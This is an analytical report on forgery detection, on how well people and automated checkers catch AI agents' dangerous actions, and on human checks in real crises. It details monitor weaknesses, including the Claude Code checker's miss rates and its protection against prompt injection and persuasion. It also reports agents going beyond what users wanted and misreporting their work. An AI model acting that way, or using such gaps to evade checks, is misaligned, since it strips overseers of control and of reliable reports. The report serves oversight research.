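Software can be very good at recognising forgeries like those it was trained on. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study, one detector classified 97% of the faces correctly, while the students classified 49% correctly. On the videos, the students scored 63% and the better of two detectors scored 49%. That detector caught 83% of the fakes, but only because it labelled most videos fake, including 86% of the real ones. Neither video detector had been trained on the collection that the test videos came from.

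Speech detectors failed in a similar way. *Warning* reports their performance as the area under the curve, which is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing would score 50%. Detectors scored 100% on familiar kinds of material and 25% on unfamiliar material, where they often labelled genuine speech as fake. Individual listeners scored about 74%. Averaging many listeners' judgements of each clip raised the score to about 95%, but an operator with ten minutes left usually cannot gather that many people.

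Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on another set of face forgeries, but between 44% and 70% on the recent videos. Retraining the best detector on clips from one new generator raised its score to at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators, but its score on the fourth, Kling 3.0, stayed at about 70%. Training on a second generator barely changed its average score, and training on a third lowered it. A company can therefore update a detector and still not know how well it will work against the tool a forger uses.

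Kamali and colleagues note that detectors also become less accurate when someone crops, resizes or compresses a picture, as social media platforms routinely do.

People and detectors seem to make different mistakes. Volunteers could not tell real footage from the LTX clips made from photographs, while three detectors scored between 80% and 84% on those clips. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes suggest combining people and detectors because they rely on different features. But a reviewer would need a way to know which to believe when the two disagree.

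General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for a forgery detector. After a train attack near Huntingdon in England, Grok told users that an AI-generated image of an injured man appeared to be a genuine photo, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025). Google Lens attributed the same image to a BBC report. CNN reports that Grok made similar mistakes about images of the Iran war. An AI agent that relied on a chatbot's check could give its operator a forged picture and wrongly say it was real.

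### A photograph of a damaged bridge

In December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England. A picture then spread on social media that appeared to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The bridge was undamaged, and the hoax delayed 32 train services.

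Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told Parliament in a written answer that Network Rail treated the image like any unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public (Department for Transport, *Railways*, 2025). Its procedure is to slow or stop trains and send people to look, while other staff check reports from drivers, security cameras and sensors on the structure. Staff can follow this procedure without first deciding whether a picture is genuine.

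Stopping the trains was reasonable because the delay was minor compared with the risk of a train reaching a broken bridge. The dam operator has no equally safe way to wait.

The procedure also lets anyone with an image generator stop a railway for a while. In November 2026, a fake picture of a collapsing bridge near Wyoming, Michigan, raised concern about the strain such images could put on the police (Dunmire, 2026, *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns*). If hoaxes become frequent, staff may start to ignore pictures of damage, just as the airline pilots switched off a warning system after repeated false alarms. They may then keep trains running when a picture shows real damage.

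## Do people who approve AI agents' actions catch the dangerous ones?

Railway staff could go and look at the bridge when the picture of it damaged appeared, but people who approve an AI agent's actions often have only the request on the screen, and may see dozens of requests a day. In the few studies that have measured how often they stop a harmful action, the rate ranges from 14% to 100%. Much of that variation seems to depend on what the reviewers had to read and how often.

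### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well those approvals worked. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

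The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the checker allowed, so adding their refusals to the checker's would have raised the share stopped only to 89.6%. Both the testers and the checker allowed the remaining 110 commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what software developers call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to requests after answering many of them. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If the timing was not random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

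Real users might catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, because the testers had no project of their own to protect and could reasonably assume that nothing in the test environment mattered. Real users might also catch fewer, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous. Each tester saw only one such command, so we can't tell whether a careful minority would catch nearly all of them or every tester would catch about one in seven.

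Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers refused. If they refused 3%, as ordinary users of Claude Code do, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8 and their threshold about 1.5 by the formulas given earlier. They would have been poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and strongly inclined to approve both, as we would expect of people who often don't read the prompt.

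Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results when it announced that the checker would replace manual approval as the default on most individual and team plans. In a blog post with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that people tire of confirming actions and that the checker is a better solution. He also pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its resistance to attack.

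### What the automated checker examines

The checker is itself a language model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Without the explanations, the agent cannot persuade the checker to make a bad decision. Leaving out the tools' results protects the checker from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

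The checker works in two stages. The first is fast, and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of Anthropic employees' real work. The second is slower and rechecks only the actions the first has flagged, which cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had flagged. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

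This design checks whether the user authorised an action, but can do little to check whether the facts behind it are true. At the dam, the checker would receive the operator's standing instructions and the agent's command to open the spillway, but not the water-level reading that led to the command, so its verdict would be the same whether the reading was true or forged. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap. If an agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the checker can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

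Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code with hidden malicious instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the checker running. This is little evidence of how well the checker works, because the models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks without it. The test also measured whether the models resisted forged instructions, which is different from noticing forged facts.

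Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, and says the checker is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review". The tester experiment does not contradict this advice, because it measured routine clicking through many prompts. It did not show how well the same people would have reviewed one request they knew was important.

### What a high approval rate can and cannot show

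In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. But careful reviewers could also approve this often, since most commands are safe. The 82% approval rate for HULA's coding plans is ambiguous in the same way.

Two reviewers with the same approval rate can catch very different numbers of dangerous requests. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. One reviewer refuses all 10, along with 20 safe requests that look odd. Another refuses 30 requests at random, and so approves an average of 9.7 of the 10 dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests. To tell them apart, someone has to insert requests known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did, or work out afterwards which requests were harmful.

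Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests that many users read them. But the comparison with permission prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. A plan is a proposal in ordinary language, and users may reject it because they prefer another approach. They have less reason to disagree with a permission prompt for a command that lists the files in a folder.

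Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval works.

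Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the checker. Users chose between manual approval and the checker, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or caution.

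### Requests in plain language

People stopped many more unwanted actions in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, 113 Americans who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each request described the action in ordinary words.

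One group approved every action individually. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. A third group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind of action, they chose whether to always allow it, never allow it, or have the assistant ask each time.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when shown | Unrequested actions stopped |
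|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Decide what the model refers | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Set rules first | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who were asked to approve each action refused about 6% of the necessary ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a threshold of about 0.7, so they could tell necessary actions from unwanted ones fairly well but leaned towards approving. They did better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they could understand the requests and saw only 18 of them, more than a third of which were unwanted. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

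Some of what Yan counts as failure may also have been a reasonable choice. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call raises this group's catch rate from 60% to 68%. Even people who judge risk carefully do not fully agree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

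Sparing people the routine requests did not make them stricter. One group judged only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, which were all seven unrequested actions and three necessary ones. They approved slightly more of the seven than people who had to judge all 18 actions. But this was a poor test of fatigue, because even the people who judged all 18 spent only about two and a half minutes deciding.

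Setting rules beforehand did not help either. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Some of the most cautious people chose "never" and so saw fewer requests, which would raise the approval rate. This cannot fully explain the result, because the rule-setting group also stopped fewer unrequested actions overall. Yan recruited part of this group later than the others, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. People felt about equally in control in all three groups.

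### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

An agent may also encounter false or misleading information while it works. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites that each contained a "dark pattern", a design that steers visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. One had a pre-ticked box for consent to share the visitor's data. Twenty-two people used half the sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on the rest.

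People avoided the pre-ticked box 33% of the time on their own and 80% of the time as supervisors. For a confusingly worded question, the figures were 45% and 82%. Supervisors did better on 10 of the 16 designs, equally well on 4 and worse on 2. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

Operator was probably responsible for much of this success. When Tang and colleagues tested it alone, it avoided 11 of the designs and paused to ask for confirmation on the other five. On those five, where a person had to decide, supervisors avoided the manipulation an average of 54% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. Supervisors also tended to abandon a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This protected them from manipulation they had not noticed.

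Supervisors reported noticing slightly less manipulation than people who used the sites themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed misleading claims about the others. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Similarly, a dam operator following an agent's account of one water-level sensor may never look at the other.

The supervisors watched recordings, which they could pause or skip. They could not take over from the agent or question it, so the experiment may understate what an active supervisor could do.

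### Reading the record of finished work

Showing people more of what an agent did has not reliably helped them find its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web agent that records its steps with screenshots and summaries. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company.

In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Someone else ordered a pizza and accepted a record stating that the agent had added three items to the basket, when it had added two.

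The second study compared ways of summarising a finished task. People identified 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible series of steps and still carry one out badly.

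For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and linked each item to the evidence for it. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary record, which is not a meaningful difference. They found errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds compared with 271. But they were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

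The ticks beside the requirements may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers prepared the list from the agent's own record, so a requirement received a green tick even when the agent had wrongly reported it as met. A tick beside "water level confirmed" could mislead a dam operator in the same way if it meant only that the agent had reported confirming the level.

### Checks that cannot reveal the fault

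People can also check an agent's work actively and still miss the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 people did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made an automatic test fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent fault, which the test did not detect. The researchers had told everyone that the test covered only basic functions.

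Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They did at least one check beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks, so lack of effort was rarely the reason they failed, but many of those checks could not have exposed the fault.

In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the fault, because the balance should have returned to zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed it. In 23 of the 71 tasks, people made only generic checks, such as repeating the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35, they produced evidence of the fault, but in five of these they didn't recognise what it meant.

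When people missed a silent fault, they still rated their confidence that the work was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so confidence was almost useless as a warning. Time was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

The researchers also used smart glasses to record eye movements and a watch to record heart and breathing measures. Neither reliably distinguished people who found a fault from those who missed it, so an employer could not rely on such devices to confirm that a reviewer was paying attention.

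A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a failed test, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. Beginners fixed 17% of silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

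Experienced developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues about similar habits. They rarely watched agents at work. When reviewing the results, many treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed it for anything odd. Some read every line when the code had to fit into an important system. But developers tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know, where they were least able to notice a mistake. One gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, although two AI models often make the same error.

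*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, also found that how closely they watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or short of time they are. Watching riskier tasks more closely is sensible, as long as the agent's own description doesn't make a dangerous action feel safe.

### How attention is lost

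These findings suggest how a dam operator could approve a false alarm while believing they had checked it. Dozens of earlier requests were sound, so the operator expects this one to be too. The agent's summary is fluent and its steps make sense. The operator asks the agent to confirm the water level, and the agent reads the same sensor again. The repeated reading adds no evidence about the water, but it makes the operator more confident and therefore less likely to phone the neighbour.

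No experiment has followed this whole sequence. Anthropic's study is the main evidence for the effect of repetition, while the evidence on summaries and generic checks comes from people who reviewed only a few tasks and had little time to tire. People can therefore miss an agent's errors even when prompts haven't worn them out, so reducing the number of prompts would not fully solve the problem.

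Asking too often could still make approval less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a system that sends a person five actions a day for approval with one that sends 500. In its mathematical model, the reviewer grows less careful as requests accumulate, so sending every action stops fewer harmful ones than sending only some. The model assumes this fatigue effect and does not test it on people, so an organisation cannot use it to work out how many requests are too many.

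Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Mitchell and colleagues link AI agents to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that operators get less practice for when they have to step in as machines do more of the work. They add that companies often train AI models on users' responses, so carelessly approving mistakes could train later agents to repeat them.

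### A case in which reviewers caught everything

Human reviewers performed much better in *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that store lessons from past tasks and use them later. The researchers tried 60 times to plant a harmful rule in an agent's memory. Automatic filters stopped 47 of the attempts, and human reviewers found and removed all 13 rules that reached the memory file. One of these rules told the agent never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files.

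With only 13 cases, even a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true catch rate of about 75%. Nguyen and colleagues also do not report how many sound entries the reviewers removed, and a reviewer who deleted everything would have caught all 13. Still, 75% would be far above the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

The task was easier in several ways. The entries were short sentences in plain English, and the harm was apparent from the words. The reviewers weren't also trying to finish a program. They worked after the agent had finished and before anyone used the memory, so they weren't holding up any action.

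In a separate test, experienced reviewers took about eight seconds per entry with software that highlighted suspicious phrases, compared with 72 seconds using a spreadsheet. In Yan's experiment, the people who approved every action also spent about eight seconds on each request. A quick decision can therefore be careful if the reviewer can see the danger in what they are reading. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an agent in constant use could produce thousands of entries a day, more than people could review even at eight seconds each.

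### What researchers have not tested

No published study appears to have tested people approving an AI agent's actions during a real emergency, or in a realistic simulation of one with forged inputs. In the experiments here, people could usually have found the problem by reading closely enough or running the right test. Anthropic's testers, for example, could see the dangerous command. But if an intruder forged the water level at the dam, the agent's request to open the spillway could be accurate except for that level, and reading the request closely might not reveal the forgery.

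Refusing an action had almost no downside in these experiments, unlike at the dam. High stakes might make reviewers read more carefully or approve whatever seems urgent.

In earlier experiments, pilots and ship's officers faced instruments that gave false readings, but they read them directly rather than through an AI agent. A test with both false data and an AI agent would have to count how often operators approve actions in response to forged emergencies and how often they refuse them in real ones. It would also need many uneventful hours before the first alarm, so that operators, like people on an ordinary night shift, are not expecting a forgery from the start.

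## What did human checks do in real crises?

No experiment combines an AI agent, forged inputs and an emergency, so the closest evidence comes from real crises. In most of these, the information came from a radar, a satellite or a database rather than an AI agent, but people still had to decide whether to believe it before anyone fired a missile or boarded a ship.

| Case | False or stale signal | Time to decide | Independent evidence within reach | Result |
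|---|---|---|---|---|
| US missile warning, 1979 | Test data that looked like a Soviet attack | Minutes | Radar and satellite stations | Officers cancelled the alarm |
| US missile warning, 1980 | Random missile counts from a faulty chip | Minutes | Radar and satellite stations | Officers cancelled the alarm |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Sunlight that a satellite took for five launches | Minutes | Ground radar, but only later | The duty officer reported a false alarm |
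| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Crew reports of a diving fighter | Under four minutes | The ship's own altitude data | 290 people killed |
| Patriot battery and British Tornado, 2003 | A computer's label of "missile" | About one minute | Very little | Two people killed |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot's wrong account of the cargo | Not reported | The intelligence behind the report | The US military called off the boarding |
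| Minab school, 2026 | A target record years out of date | Years | Satellite pictures and public listings | More than 150 people killed |

The accounts of the American cases before 2026 come mainly from official inquiries. The accounts of the two 2026 cases rely heavily on anonymous sources and on an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published, so some details may turn out to be wrong.

### Test data and a faulty chip

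On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon, its backup command post and Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers then contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and the alarm ended in less than ten minutes. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reported in 1981 that data from a test scenario had entered the computers that handled live warnings.

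Four command posts received the same false warning of an attack, but their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single report because the same computers supplied all four. The stations could establish whether the attack was real because the test data had entered the system downstream of their readings.

On 3 June 1980, missile counts appeared on the screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. NORAD continuously sent these command posts test messages, with a zero where the number of missiles would go. A failed computer chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, the command posts' displays did not match, and NORAD's own screens showed no attack. Officers checked with NORAD, found that the sensors had detected nothing and cancelled the alert. The fault returned three days later, while engineers were still looking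 for its cause.

In a well-known story, a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of an attack, and a later call cancelled the warning just before he would have told the president. The story fits the night-time alarm of June 1980 better than the 1979 alarm that writers often link it to, which happened mid-morning in Washington.

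In both years, forces began to move before anyone had finished checking the warning. The danger was limited because these moves could be reversed. A crew can shut down a bomber's engines and a fighter can land again, so the officers could prepare for an attack while they tested the warning. Opening a spillway is different because the operator can't recover the water once it's released.

### Petrov's five missiles

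Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellites' control centre south of Moscow. Most of what we know about that night comes from accounts he and his former commander, General Yury Votintsev, gave in the 1990s, not from Soviet records.

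Petrov told *The Washington Post* in 1999 that he telephoned his superiors and said the alarm was false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, gives the popular version, in which he decided not to alert them. Petrov had no launch button. His job was to assess the satellites' warning and pass on his judgement, and other people would have decided what to do. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone.

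Petrov said he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Operators watching its images could not see any launches. Ground radar could have provided independent evidence, but any missiles would have taken several more minutes to rise into its view. Petrov later described his decision as close to a coin toss. The radars detected nothing, and investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

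Petrov was right that the alarm was false, but his main argument would have given the wrong answer in a real but small attack, such as one meant to destroy Soviet command posts before a larger wave arrived.

The three nuclear alarms also don't show that officers can tell a real attack from a false alarm. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have the same perfect record. The alarms do show that officers under great pressure looked for other evidence or hesitated instead of simply accepting what the computer showed.

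### A correct computer and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew said with what the ship's computers recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. In the minutes before the ship fired, crew members told the captain that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter, then that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

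The mistake seems to have begun with a genuine signal from another aircraft. One operator picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty's team thought it probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner moved away. Once the crew believed an F-14 was approaching, some of them interpreted later readings to fit that belief. The team called this "scenario fulfillment" and named stress as a likely cause.

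The captain fired a little under four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. Its altitude was available on the ship's consoles, but the large screens in front of him did not show it, so he relied on what people called out. A crew member looked for the flight in an airline timetable but failed to match it because it had left almost half an hour late. The ship also radioed warnings, and the lack of a reply made the aircraft seem more hostile, but the airliner's pilots may not have realised that the calls were meant for them. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain acknowledged this but received no further evidence for it. The captain of a nearby American frigate, which was tracking the same aircraft, had judged that it was not a threat.

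The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Fourteen months earlier, the frigate USS *Stark* had tracked an approaching Iraqi jet without firing at it, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. A captain who remembered the *Stark* would fire on less evidence, and might be right to. But that doesn't explain why the crew reported that the aircraft was descending while the display showed it climbing.

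The *Vincennes* case is hard to reconcile with the view that the human is the safeguard. The crew had correct data from the machine and lost it as they passed it from person to person. The automation-bias experiments measured a different failure, how often people follow a machine that is wrong. A system that accurately summarised the recorded altitude for the captain might have saved the airliner.

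### One minute at a Patriot battery

On 23 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system misclassified his aircraft as a missile.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's crew checked for a friendly identification signal but received none, and the board thought the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily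 compare its track with what other units saw.

The crew had about one minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they followed the rules for self-defence. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, without the crew having to spot the error themselves. But to the crew, waiting meant risking their lives, because the object might have been a missile.

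A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot worked largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the system flagged every real missile and mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. It would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. The same accuracy would cause far fewer accidents, relative to the missiles stopped, in a war with more missiles and fewer friendly aircraft.

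The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That would help if they also had more evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide whether to fire, but they had almost no evidence except the computer's classification.

### A chatbot's error in a standard report

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

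*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

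Officials found the mistake when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. By then, aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. A colleague who saw the chatbot's answer on a screen might have asked what it was based on, but readers of a finished report expect that someone has already asked. CNN's account suggests that the familiar format made the error look like ordinary intelligence. The report also didn't show that a chatbot had made the identification.

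Poorly sourced reports existed long before chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder for them to see the source.

The human check caught the error late, and nobody has reported what made officials look again. Keating points out that CNN's report does not explain how the error came to light. The safeguard may have worked as intended, if a rule required someone to re-read the sources before a boarding, but if one official just happened to be curious, the next false report might get through. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not say what the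 ship was carrying. The claim that boarding it would have led to war is one source's opinion, and it matters less for judging human checks than why officials looked again.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during an attack on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard military base.

There is strong evidence that the United States struck the school, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran was responsible, but offered no evidence. The next day, according to ProPublica, the investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, striking next to the school. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles.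 The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (Centcom), testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

The number of deaths is less certain. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) gave an early figure of about 165, while Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the UN mission counted 157 deaths, including 123 children, and that a separate UN message from July cited information that at least 168 people had died. The mission's count is probably the best available, because it comes from an investigation into the strike that neither side in the war conducted.

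#### How the record went out of date

In nearly every account, the cause was outdated information. The school had once been part of the base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a wall had separated them since 2015, that the school had its own entrances by early 2016, and that its play area was visible on Google Earth. American military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

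At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. But the analyst's tool had no connection to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its record. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

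Human review had therefore both succeeded and failed before the war began. The analyst assessed the site correctly by checking evidence of what was actually there. Later reviewers apparently checked it against the database, which contained the error, so their check could not reveal it.

Sources disagree about whether anyone had a real chance to catch the error just before the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), military experts say that reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and would have asked for a closer image comparison if something had seemed odd. With only old information, they would have had little reason to ask. The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether analysts carried out target vetting, an optional step in which they test the intelligence behind a target.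 The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which draws on CNN, says that analysts could not update all the target data before the attacks began.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have noticed the school, but they did not assess the site. According to EconoTimes's summary, Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Human Rights Watch argued in March (*Iran*, 2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

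#### What AI contributed

The US military planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan attacks. Early reports played down its part in the error. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who build target lists, and he argued that AI might have spotted the school.

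Later reports described a larger role for AI. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Centcom personnel trusted its recommendations too much. According to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of US reporting by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

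If that is right, staff assumed that the software was checking the age of the data, while the software's maker assumed that the military was. Staff who wait for a flag that the system was never built to raise are making an omission error, even if they examine every flag that does appear.

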